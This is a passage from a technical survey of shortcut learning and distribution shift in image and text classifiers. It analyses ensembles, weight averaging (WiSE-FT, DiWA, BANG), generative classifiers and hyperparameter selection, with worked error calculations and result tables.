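Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though one was enough on MNIST-CIFAR. On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the shortcut never fails in training, DivDis with four target labels beat both DFR and ERM with 128. The comparison is somewhat uneven because DivDis also trained on unlabelled target images and the other two did not. A person can also pick the right head without target labels by viewing a heat map of the pixels that influence each head, which can show that one head relies on the digit and the other on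 the vehicle.

*Active learning* is the practice of requesting informative labels. The standard method is to label the examples about which the model is least certain, but this works badly with a single classifier that relies on a shortcut. A classifier that has learned the background confidently misclassifies a waterbird on land, so the method may never select the pictures that would correct it.

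Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, get round this by using metadata that identifies each image's source, such as a camera or a hospital. They average the model's uncertainty over all the unlabelled images from each source, then spend the labelling budget on the source with the highest average. Individual uncertainties may be misleading, but a source full of unfamiliar combinations should still have a high average.

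They tested this on a pool of 4,000 coloured digits from four sources, one of which reversed the usual link between colour and label. The table gives the mean number of labels each method needed to reach a given worst-group accuracy:

| Images to label | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | Not reached |
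| Most uncertain individual images | 350 | 736 | Not reached |
| Random | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

On Camelyon17, the method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst hospital, while equal sampling needed 464. However, all five hospitals were in the pool, so this is an easier task than the WILDS test, where the fifth hospital contributes no labels.

The method depends on sources that differ in the relevant way. Its lead narrowed as Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues mixed the two kinds of image within each source, but with twelve sources it still led at a 10% mixture. It gained little on CelebA, and they attribute this to hair colour being easier to learn than the shortcut, gender.

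### Choosing the settings

Every method in this section has settings, such as λ, the length of pretraining or the stopping point, that someone must choose by measuring accuracy on some data. If those data contain the shortcut, this choice can cancel the method's effect. In the first two-bit example, the ERM classifier averages 85% accuracy in the training environments and the invariant classifier 75%, so anyone who tunes λ on in-distribution validation data will set it to zero. In an environment with reversed colour, the invariant classifier ranks higher, with 75% accuracy against 10% for the ERM classifier.

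*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in real training runs, where checkpoints with high validation accuracy did poorly on test data. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored 86.7% on the worst group when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% when they were chosen by average accuracy. DivDis fell only from 85.6% to 81.0%. A method that produces a head for each feature loses less from a poor choice of settings, because the choice between features is made later, with separate labels.

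The selection rule can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares ERM and IRM on photographs from camera traps in four locations, each serving once as the test set. With settings chosen on the training locations, IRM averaged 47.9% accuracy and ERM 47.2%. With settings chosen by holding out one training location at a time, IRM averaged 44.0% and ERM 46.3%.

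On Camelyon17, where no shortcut makes validation accuracy misleading, the rule for choosing settings matters less. Frozen two-round Bonsai features gained 0.4 to 1.6 points when Zhang and colleagues chose settings on the fourth hospital instead of the three training hospitals. As the penalty weight varied, accuracy changed smoothly with Bonsai features but erratically with ERM features. Validation accuracy was also a better guide to test accuracy with Bonsai features under either rule. These are practical reasons to use rich representations even where the average gain is small.

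Choosing settings on the test distribution avoids the problem but uses information that a user would not have. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that selecting by worst-group accuracy leaks information in a similar way when a method claims to need no group labels. It uses in-distribution validation for fairness, but acknowledges that this may not be the best guide. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that almost every method for spurious correlations uses group-labelled data to tune its settings, and that someone who has such data would do better to fit the final layer on it.

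## When averaging over many spurious features reduces error

Building an output ensemble requires no information about where a shortcut fails. Ensembles often do well under distribution shift even though they keep all their members' spurious features. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models' errors combine. They came to the question through WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pretrained and a fine-tuned network. The averaged network correctly classifies many images that both original networks get wrong.

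Their illustration has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model learns shape and background, and another learns shape and fur. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass:

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
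| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models misclassify the dog, the first because of the grass and the second because of the brown fur. Their average is right because both give "dog" a high score, while each gives its highest score to a different wrong class.

If the dog had dotted fur instead, both models would answer "cow" and so would their average. With only two classes, averaging can never correct the answer when both models are wrong, because they must both give the same wrong answer. The scores also need to be on a similar scale. If the second model's scores were three times as large, the average would be (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) and the answer would be "camel". Lin and colleagues propose BANG, a variant of WiSE-FT, to address this problem.

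### Counting the errors in a three-class model

Lin and colleagues define a simple model of distribution shift to work out how often averaging helps. Every feature indicates one of three classes. Invariant features always indicate the true class. Spurious features also indicate the true class throughout training, but at test time each one has probability p of instead indicating a class drawn at random from all three. A spurious feature is therefore right with probability 1 − 2p/3 and indicates each wrong class with probability p/3. At p = 0.9, it is right 40% of the time.

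The draw applies to a whole test environment, so in one environment all the dogs might stand on grass. Accuracy is averaged over many such environments and over the features' independent draws.

All the features predict the label perfectly in the training data, so a classifier fitted to that data gives them equal weight. The score of each class is then the number of features that indicate it, plus a little noise that decides ties.

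In the paper's first example, each model learns two invariant and three spurious features, and the two models have no features in common. The true class starts with two votes. A single model can go wrong in only two ways:

| Votes of the three spurious features | Votes for the true class and its strongest rival | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three for one wrong class | 2 and 3: error | 2p³/27 |
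| Two for one wrong class, one for the other | 2 and 2: tie | 6p³/27 |

If even one spurious feature indicates the true class, that class has at least three votes and its rivals have at most two. A tie produces an error half the time, so the error rate is

2p³/27 + 3p³/27 = 5p³/27.

When the two models are averaged, the true class starts with four votes and six spurious features are in play:

| Votes of the six spurious features | Votes for the true class and its strongest rival | Probability |
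|---|---|---|
| All six for one wrong class | 4 and 6: error | 2p⁶/729 |
| Five for one wrong class, one for the other | 4 and 5: error | 12p⁶/729 |
| Five for one wrong class, one for the true class | 5 and 5: tie | 12(p/3)⁵(1 − 2p/3) |
| Four for one wrong class, two for the other | 4 and 4: tie | 30p⁶/729 |

Counting ties as half errors again gives

2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729.

At p = 0.9, the error rate falls from 13.5% for one model to 2.7% for the average. The improvement is larger for small p, because the average's error shrinks with the fifth power of p instead of the third.

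The ensemble formula matches the one Lin and colleagues print, but the single-model formula does not. Their proposition gives a single-model error of p³/9, while the proof in their appendix gives 5p³/27. The proof is right. At p = 0.9, its formula gives an accuracy of 86.5%, close to the 86.6% in their simulation, whereas p³/9 gives 91.9%. The printed figure equals the contribution of the ties alone, so they may have left out the definite errors by mistake. It understates how much averaging helps in this example.

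Little of the improvement here comes from the case that motivated the theory, in which both models are wrong but their average is right. The models share no features, so their errors are independent, and both are wrong only 0.135² = 1.8% of the time. Averaging raises accuracy by 10.8 points, so at least nine of those points come from cases in which only one model is wrong. The average is usually right in those cases because a wrong model's lead for the wrong class is at most one vote, while a right model's lead for the correct class can be as large as five.

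For the same reason, averaging can help even with two classes. If p = 0.9 and a spurious feature that breaks down indicates either class at random, the same count gives an error of 9.1% for one model and 3.9% for the pair.

### The general result

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues replace the count with a normal approximation. Consider the true class's lead over one particular wrong class, for a model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features. Each invariant feature adds one to the lead. A spurious feature adds one with probability 1 − 2p/3 and subtracts one with probability p/3, which comes to 1 − p on average. The average lead is therefore (1 − p)n_s + n_v. Only the spurious features vary, so the standard deviation of the lead grows in proportion to √n_s. Accuracy rises with the ratio of the two:

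t = ((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s.

For the average of two models, the numerator includes the invariant and spurious features of both. If the models share n_so spurious features, each of these has two votes that always go to the same class, which makes the lead more variable. The quantity under the square root becomes the sum of the two models' spurious feature counts plus 2n_so.

The following scores use p = 0.9. Unless the table specifies otherwise, each model has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features:

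| Model or pair | Score t |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.57 |
| Two models with no spurious features in common | 2.21 |
| Two models with 10 spurious features in common | 1.81 |
| Two models with the same 20 spurious features | 1.57 |
| One model averaged with a partner that has 20 other spurious features and no invariant ones | 1.42 |
| One model with 5 invariant and only 6 spurious features | 2.29 |

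A score of 1.57 corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%, and 2.21 to about 99%. Simulations match the approximation reasonably well. In one, the two models had 5 and 4 invariant features, and each had 20 spurious ones. Their accuracies were 94.0% and 89.4% separately and 97.8% together, compared with the predicted 98.0% for the pair.

Averaging two models that share no spurious features multiplies the score by √2, because the average lead doubles while its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2. If the models share all their spurious features, the average lead and its standard deviation both double, so the score stays the same even if their invariant features are entirely different.

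Different spurious features are not enough on their own, however. A partner with no invariant features lowers the score to 1.42, so the first model does better alone. With one invariant feature, the partner would raise the score to 1.58, just above the first model's. The diversity penalties reward a second model for differing from the first whether or not it learns anything invariant. Averaging models trained this way is therefore safe only if most of them have learned some invariant features. Otherwise, it is better to select one, as Teney and colleagues and Lee and colleagues do.

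### Averaging compared with removing the spurious features

The formula supports a narrower claim than Lin and colleagues' general case for keeping many diverse spurious features.

For a single model, the score equals (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s. Adding spurious features lowers the score until n_s reaches n_v/(1 − p), then raises it. With 5 invariant features and p = 0.9, the score reaches its minimum of 1.41 at 50 spurious features. A model would need 125 spurious features to do as well as it does with 20.

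Removing spurious features works much better in this model. Cutting one model's spurious features from 20 to 6 gives a score of 2.29, slightly above the averaged pair's, and an exact count gives an accuracy of 99.4%. With four or fewer spurious features, the model makes no errors because they can never outweigh the five invariant ones.

The theory favours averaging two models over using either one alone. Suppose two models share all five invariant features and none of their spurious ones. Averaging still raises the score to 2.21, although neither model has an invariant feature that the other lacks. Each invariant feature appears in both models but each spurious feature appears in only one, so averaging halves the weight of each spurious feature relative to the invariant features. Averaging therefore reduces error by spreading the same total spurious influence over more features. Reducing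 that total would help further but, unlike averaging, requires knowing which features are spurious.

The comparison is also biased towards removal, because the invariant features in this model are never wrong. Real invariant features make errors, and a spurious feature that still does better than chance after the shift can correct some of them, so removing it can increase error. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute recent findings that ERM does better under shift when it uses all available variables, not just the causal ones, to hidden confounding, meaning unobserved factors that influence both the inputs and the label. They prove that when those factors shift, good predictions require relationships specific to each environment, not just invariant ones. This is a reason to keep non-causal features that doesn't depend on cancelling errors.

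### MultiColorMNIST and SingleColorMNIST

To test the theory on trained networks, Lin and colleagues built *MultiColorMNIST*, in which each image contains a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. The ten digits are the classes. In training, the colour of every patch matches the class perfectly, so the first patch might always be white when the digit is a five. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability p. *SingleColorMNIST* is the same except that all 32 patches in an image share one colour, so there is only one spurious feature.

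They trained small networks with 64 hidden units from different random seeds and averaged their outputs. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The figures for sixteen networks come from a separate set of runs, and the last column is what a classifier would score on SingleColorMNIST if it used the colour and ignored the digit:

| p | MultiColor: one network | Two averaged | Sixteen averaged | SingleColor: one network | Sixteen averaged | Colour alone |
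|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 86.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| 0.8 | 48.9 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| 0.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 34.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 |

With many colours, averaging two networks gained 7.2 points at p = 0.7 and 3.0 points at p = 0.9. Averaging sixteen gained considerably more, although most of the improvement came with the first four. With a single colour, averaging even sixteen networks gained nothing. Both results fit the formula, in which averaging helps only to the extent that the models have different spurious features. Lin and colleagues also blacked out one patch at a time to see how the predictions changed. Each network relied on its own subset of the patches, and the average relied on more of them.

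The last column suggests that the networks barely used the digit. On SingleColorMNIST, they scored within half a point of what colour alone would give, so they had learned essentially nothing usable about the digit's shape. Colour predicted the label perfectly in training, as the shortcut does in MNIST-CIFAR, and it is easier to learn than the digit. The networks trained on MultiColorMNIST needed the digit even less, because they had 32 perfect shortcuts.

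If so, the gain there came from pooling many weak clues. At p = 0.9 a patch has the right colour 19% of the time and each wrong colour 9% of the time, so the patches together still carry considerable information. A classifier that gave all 32 patches equal votes and ignored the digit would be right somewhat more than half the time, well above the sixteen networks' 34.5%. The experiment confirms that averaging over more spurious features can help when each remains slightly informative. It does little to test the theory's other claim, that the models share invariant features which determine the prediction when the spurious ones disagree.

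It also shows how much accuracy is lost by not removing the shortcuts. A small network trained on plain MNIST digits classifies well over 90% of them correctly, however the colours might change, and no ensemble in the table reaches that accuracy.

### Shifts that reverse a correlation or break several at once

The theory assumes that a spurious feature becomes unreliable at test time but not systematically misleading. Even at p = 1, the feature indicates each of the three classes equally often. In ColoredMNIST, by contrast, the relationship between colour and label reverses at test time.

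Averaging makes a reversal like this worse. Suppose that each of a model's 20 spurious features is right 10% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong classes 45% of the time. Each feature then subtracts an average of 0.35 from the true class's lead. With 5 invariant features, the average lead is 5 − 7 = −2, so a wrong class usually wins. Averaging with a similar model that has different spurious features again doubles the average lead but increases its standard deviation only by a factor of √2, which makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Here that outcome is an error, so the pair is wrong more often than either model alone.

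The other main assumption is that spurious features fail independently. In real pictures they often fail together, since moving from a pasture to a beach changes the colour of the ground, its texture, the light and the horizon all at once. To see how much this matters, suppose that every pair of spurious features has a correlation r in its contributions to the lead, both within and between the models. The variance of the lead then grows with n_s(1 + (n_s − 1)r) instead of n_s. With the numbers used before, the scores are:

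| Correlation r | One model | Two models averaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 2.21 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 3% |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes most of the benefit, and adding more models could then never raise the score above 1.11. Counting the distinct spurious features in an ensemble can therefore be misleading. A dozen features of a beach may behave almost like one feature when the background changes, which would make a natural dataset more like SingleColorMNIST than MultiColorMNIST.

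Lin and colleagues do not measure this correlation in natural images. That would require identifying the spurious features that real networks use, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much a network relies on these features.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Theorists working on invariance methods usually judge a model by its performance in the worst environment it could meet. Lin and colleagues instead average performance over environments. Whether an ensemble counts as robust depends on which of these measures is used.

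In Lin and colleagues' first example, all the spurious features indicate the same wrong class in at least one environment. In that environment, a single model has two features that indicate the right class and three that indicate the wrong one, while the ensemble has four and six, so both are wrong almost every time. Lin and colleagues prove that averaging essentially does not improve worst-case accuracy, and they consider that measure too pessimistic to explain why ensembles do well in practice.

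Averaging lowers the probability of meeting such an environment. At p = 0.9, one model has a 5.4% chance of being almost always wrong about a given class, while the ensemble has a 1.0% chance. (These figures exclude ties, in which a model is right about half the time.) A company that deploys a classifier at hundreds of hospitals with unrelated peculiarities would benefit from this reduction. It is less useful to someone who will use the classifier in one place and cannot tolerate a failure there, and it gives no protection against an adversary who can choose the background.

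*Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, by Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, takes a position between these two. It considers the worst-case error over all sufficiently diverse test distributions within a known domain, which would presumably exclude a test set in which every dog is brown and stands on grass. The choice between such criteria depends on which changes are likely, and no theorem can determine that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that no algorithm is robust to every shift, and that a theory of OOD generalisation can only state, test and exploit assumptions about the shift.

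### Generative classifiers

Averaging separately trained networks is not the only way to bring more features into a prediction. The classifiers discussed so far are *discriminative*, which means that they learn the probability of a label given the input, P(y | x). A *generative classifier* learns how likely an input is given its label, P(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y).

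A generative model of cow pictures therefore has to account for both the animal and the background.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from current generative models. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise given each possible label, and chose the label with the lowest error, averaged over several noise samples. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a label token, then chose the label that made the test comment most probable.

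They trained every model from scratch and chose all settings by in-distribution accuracy. The "best alternative" is the best of three discriminative methods designed to counter shortcuts, including Just Train Twice and a version of DFR that balances classes because it has no group labels. The first three columns of figures give accuracy at the unseen hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the rest, in per cent:

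| Dataset | ERM | Best alternative | Generative | In-distribution: ERM / generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 / 96.8 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 / 91.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 / 98.3 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 / 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 / 79.8 |

The generative classifiers did best under shift on all five datasets, although they led by only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, they scored eight points higher than ERM on the worst group but almost eleven points lower in distribution. The Waterbirds result is the most striking, but training from scratch put the discriminative networks at a severe disadvantage there. In Kirichenko and colleagues' earlier experiments with ImageNet pretraining, ERM came close to the generative classifier's score, and DFR with group labels exceeded it.

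Model size does not seem to explain the results. The image generators had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was smaller than the discriminative network in the table. The main drawback of generative classifiers is the amount of computation each prediction needs, which Li and colleagues describe as impractically high for diffusion models.

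A further experiment on CivilComments is evidence against one possible explanation of these results, that generative classifiers are robust because they use every feature, much as a large ensemble would. Li and colleagues moved the label token from the beginning of each comment to the end, so that the same network learned to model the whole text and then predict the label from it. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a network trained only to predict the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. Learning to model all of the input therefore did not improve worst-group accuracy when the network still classified by P(y | x).

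Gradient starvation may partly explain this. On CivilComments, the discriminative network's gradient on the majority group soon vanished. The generative network's gradient stayed roughly constant on both the majority and minority groups, since a generative model can always make a particular comment a little more probable.

The other part is how a generative classifier weights its features. Li and colleagues studied this in a small example where the label is +1 or −1. An invariant feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, a spurious feature has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand further features are pure noise. Their generative method was *linear discriminant analysis*, which fits a normal distribution to each class. It gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression, the discriminative method,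 needed thousands of examples to stop relying on it heavily.

Linear discriminant analysis weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. The invariant feature hardly varies within a class, so with unlimited data it contributes about 20 times as much to the score as the spurious one. When Li and colleagues raised the noise in the invariant feature from 0.15 to 0.6, that ratio fell to about 1.25, and linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. They conclude that generative classifiers give more weight to features that are consistently predictive, and that neither generative nor discriminative classifiers are better on all data.

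Generative classifiers thus learn the spurious features, but in this example, at least, they gain by giving those features little weight rather than by averaging over them. This is closer to selection than to an ensemble. This kind of selection needs no environment labels, but it does need training examples on which the shortcut fails. If the spurious feature in the example were right 99.5% of the time, its variance within each class would be so small that the classifier would give it more weight than the invariant feature. In MultiColorMNIST, where every patch is perfectly consistent in training, the same rule would favour the colours over the digit.

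## Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models

An output ensemble of sixteen networks runs all sixteen for every prediction, and so does a classifier on their joined representations. *Weight averaging* avoids this cost by averaging the parameters themselves. If M networks have the same architecture and weights θ₁ to θ_M, the averaged network has the weights

θ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M) / M.

Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models produces one network the same size as each original, so it takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The original models still have to be trained, and not every set of networks can be averaged.

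### Why the members need a shared start

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network even when both compute the same function. Suppose each has two hidden units and scores an image by shape minus colour. In the first network, unit 1 measures shape and unit 2 measures colour, with output weights of 1 and −1. In the second, the units are swapped, so the output weights are −1 and 1. After averaging, both units measure the same mixture of shape and colour and both output weights are 0, so every image scores zero. Lin and colleagues note that averaging two networks trained from different random weights often gives results close to random guessing.

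Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually don't have this problem, probably because their units mostly keep the roles they had after pretraining. The error stays low everywhere on the straight line between the weights of two such networks, including at the midpoint, which is their average. This property is called *linear mode connectivity*. Researchers still haven't settled why it holds. Yunis argues that the usual theoretical explanations don't account for it and proposes one based on how the singular values and vectors of the weights change in training.

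When the models' weights are close together, averaging them gives much the same predictions as averaging the models' outputs. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the result that the two methods' predictions differ by an amount on the order of Δ², where Δ is the largest distance between any model's weights and the average. Halving these distances therefore cuts the difference to about a quarter.

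### WiSE-FT

CLIP is a network pretrained to match images with their captions. It can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the names of the classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy on ImageNet but can reduce its accuracy on other datasets. For one of the smaller CLIP models, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 48.7% to 44.2%.

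WiSE-FT, introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), mixes the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_pretrained + α·θ_fine-tuned.

The paper reports gains of 4 to 6 points over earlier methods under distribution shift, while maintaining or improving ImageNet accuracy. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Lin and colleagues list for a larger CLIP model. The last column is for BANG, their variant of WiSE-FT.

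| Test set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-V2: a recreated test set | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet-R: artistic and other renditions | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 54.8 |
| ObjectNet: cluttered scenes and unusual poses | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
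| Mean of the five variants | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

WiSE-FT did better than both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks it averages on every test set, though by only 0.4 points on ImageNet itself. Of the two, the fine-tuned network did better on ImageNet-V2 and the pretrained network did better on the other four variants, so a user choosing between them would need to know which shift to expect.

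### Images that both members get wrong

Lin and colleagues sorted the images by which of the three networks (the two members and their average) classified them correctly. In every dataset, both members were right and the average was wrong on about 0.5% of images. The average was right on many more images that both members got wrong, especially in the shifted test sets.

To allow for answers that change by chance, they subtracted the first share from the second. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the difference was larger than the averaged model's gain over the better of its two members, which was 1.1% and 2.4% of all images according to the accuracies in the table. So on images where exactly one member was right, the averaged model did worse than the better member alone. This is the reverse of the small three-class example, where nearly all the gain came from cases in which one model was right.

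These counts show that the members often make different mistakes, as in the example of the brown dog on grass. They don't show that spurious features cause them. Heat maps suggest that the two networks respond to different parts of an image, but any two classifiers that favour different wrong classes could produce the same pattern, and with 1,000 ImageNet classes there are many wrong ones.

### Model soups and DiWA

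People who fine-tune a network usually try several settings and keep only the version with the best validation accuracy. *Model soups* (2022) instead averages the weights of several versions, which often gives a better model than the best single version.

DiWA, the method of Ramé and colleagues, applies the same idea to shifts between domains and tries to make the members more diverse. For squared loss, they break down the expected error of an average of M networks as

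bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M + a term that grows with the distance between the members.

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how far a single run departs from that average, and covariance measures how far two runs depart from it in the same direction. If the covariance is half the variance, averaging 20 networks reduces the variance part of the error to 52.5%, and adding more networks cannot bring it below half. More diverse networks have a lower covariance, but the last term of the error grows if their weights move too far apart.

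Earlier methods such as SWAD average snapshots from one training run, which are very similar to each other. DiWA instead averages the weights from separate runs that differ in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, batch order, image augmentation and number of steps. All the runs start from the same pretrained network and the same final layer, and their settings vary only mildly. The user can average all the runs, or add them in order of validation accuracy and keep each one only if it improves the averaged model.

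On Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging snapshots and averaging separate runs gave about the same accuracy with few networks, but separate runs did better as they added more. When the networks were trained with extreme settings or started with different final layers, the average could be worse than the individual networks. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found a similar limit in language models fine-tuned for different tasks. Training them for longer lowered the bias but raised the variance, and plain averages became worse. Methods that drop small or conflicting weight changes before merging worked better.

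The main test was DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into domains that are held out in turn for testing. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent. The last column gives results for fitting the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network, as Kumar et al. proposed.

| Method | Random final layer | Final layer fitted first |
|---|---|---|
| One network (ERM) | 64.6 | 65.6 |
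| Weight average of snapshots from one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, selected from 20 runs | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

DiWA's 68.0% is 1.1 points above the best earlier result, SWAD's 66.9%, but 0.9 of those points come from fitting the final layer first, which the SWAD result did not use. With a random final layer, averaging 60 runs beats SWAD by 0.2 points. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the data, so together they trained on more images than any single run. SWAD, which averages snapshots from one run, gets most of the gain over ERM with far less computation.

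Using different training objectives may add some useful diversity. On the art images of Office-Home, DiWA scored 67.3% (standard deviation 0.2 points) when every member used ERM. It scored 68.4% (standard deviation 0.4 points) when some members instead used Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, or Coral, which makes feature statistics similar across environments.

Ramé and colleagues state that weight averaging cannot fix a shift in which the relation between input and label changes, and their results on ColoredMNIST illustrate this. Lin and colleagues claim that averaging reduces errors from spurious features. The two claims are compatible because averaging helps against spurious features that only some runs learn. Such features make the runs disagree and so add to the variance, whereas a spurious feature that every run learns adds to the bias. This fits the results on MultiColorMNIST,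 where averaging helped, and on SingleColorMNIST, where it did not.

### How weight averaging counts shared features

Several studies have found that averaging weights works better than averaging outputs under distribution shift, although weight averaging was meant only as an approximation of output averaging that takes less compute. Lin and colleagues explain this with the model in which each feature counts as a vote for a class. In that model, each network has two layers, one that selects features and one that weights them.

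A feature that only one network has learned counts once under either method. If both have learned it, output averaging counts it twice. Weight averaging adds the two feature layers, which doubles the feature's value, and adds the two final layers, which doubles the feature's weight, so the feature counts four times. Weight averaging therefore increases the relative influence of features that the networks share, whether they are invariant or spurious.

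The formulas give the scores below for two models that each have 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, when a spurious feature has a 90% chance of becoming random at test time. A higher score means higher accuracy. One model alone scores 1.57.

| Features that both models have learned | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 5 invariant | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| 5 invariant and 10 spurious | 1.81 | 1.94 |
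| 1 invariant and 2 spurious | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| 10 spurious | 1.81 | 1.19 |

Weight averaging does much better when the models share only invariant features. When they share only spurious features, it does worse than a single model, although output averaging still helps.

Lin and colleagues state that, for weight averaging to do better than output averaging, the shared fraction of the invariant features divided by the shared fraction of the spurious ones must exceed 3(1 − p)n_s/n_v, which is 1.2 in this example. Their formulas imply a stricter condition when the overlaps are small: the ratio must exceed 3 + 2(1 − p)n_s/n_v, or 3.8 here. In the fourth row of the table, the models share 20% of their invariant features and 10% of their spurious ones. This ratio of 2 meets the stated condition but not the stricter one, and output averaging does better.

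Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks usually meet the condition, because invariant features are few and most networks learn them, while spurious features are numerous and each network learns a different subset. That may be true of pretrained networks on varied photographs, but it is less plausible when one shortcut is much easier to learn than anything else. For example, all of Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digits in MNIST-CIFAR. Weight averaging would favour such a shortcut even more than output averaging does.

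The experimental evidence for this account is indirect. Weight averaging beat output averaging on the ImageNet variants, where both the pretrained and the fine-tuned CLIP should have features of the relevant objects. It was no better on four datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches few relevant features. These results fit the account, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody measured which features the networks shared. On DomainBed, DiWA with 20 runs trailed the output ensemble by 0.3 points when the final layer was randomly initialized and led by 0.4 when it was fitted before fine-tuning, so weight averaging had no large or consistent advantage there.

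### Unequal confidence and BANG

Averaging also works less well when one model is much more confident than the other. If a network's features and final weights are both λ times as large, its scores are λ² times as large. The predicted class stays the same, but at λ² = 5 a probability of 58% can become 99%. When the two networks are averaged, the larger features then outweigh the other network's. In the example with two invariant and three spurious features per model, Lin and colleagues prove that scaling one model so that λ² is above 5 lowers the average's accuracy by more than 3.4 points at p = 0.9.

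Fine-tuned CLIP is overconfident in this way. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was over 70%, but its accuracy was 37%. This helps to explain why WiSE-FT did poorly on images that only one member got right, since the fine-tuned network's prediction could outweigh the other member's even when it was wrong. Rescaling the fine-tuned network's outputs so that its confidence matched its accuracy on ImageNet did not solve the problem, because it remained overconfident on the shifted images.

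BANG (balanced averaging) makes the network less confident during fine-tuning, then averages its weights with those of the pretrained network. It reduces confidence with Mixup and *label smoothing*, which moves a small part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Mean accuracy on the five variants was 63.0% with WiSE-FT and rose to 63.9% with label smoothing, 64.7% with Mixup and 64.9% with both.

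Better calibration might not be the reason, because the two techniques also raised the fine-tuned network's own accuracy under shift from 53.8% to 56.6%. As a control, Lin and colleagues only reduced the size of the ordinary fine-tuned network's weights in the average. This left accuracy at 63.0% when applied to the final layer alone and gave 64.1% when applied to the whole network.

They take this as evidence that calibration matters, but the control is weaker than it looks. They reduced the fine-tuned weights by lowering α, the mixing weight of WiSE-FT, and chose the best α separately for each test set. Some of the gain could come from relying more on the pretrained network, which did better than the fine-tuned one on four of the five variants. A comparison with other image alterations is more convincing. Flips, rotations and colour changes did not reduce overconfidence, and averages that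 used them scored only 63.1% to 63.4%.

### Planted shortcuts in merged networks

None of these experiments identifies the spurious features in an average. Two studies did so by planting shortcuts of their own.

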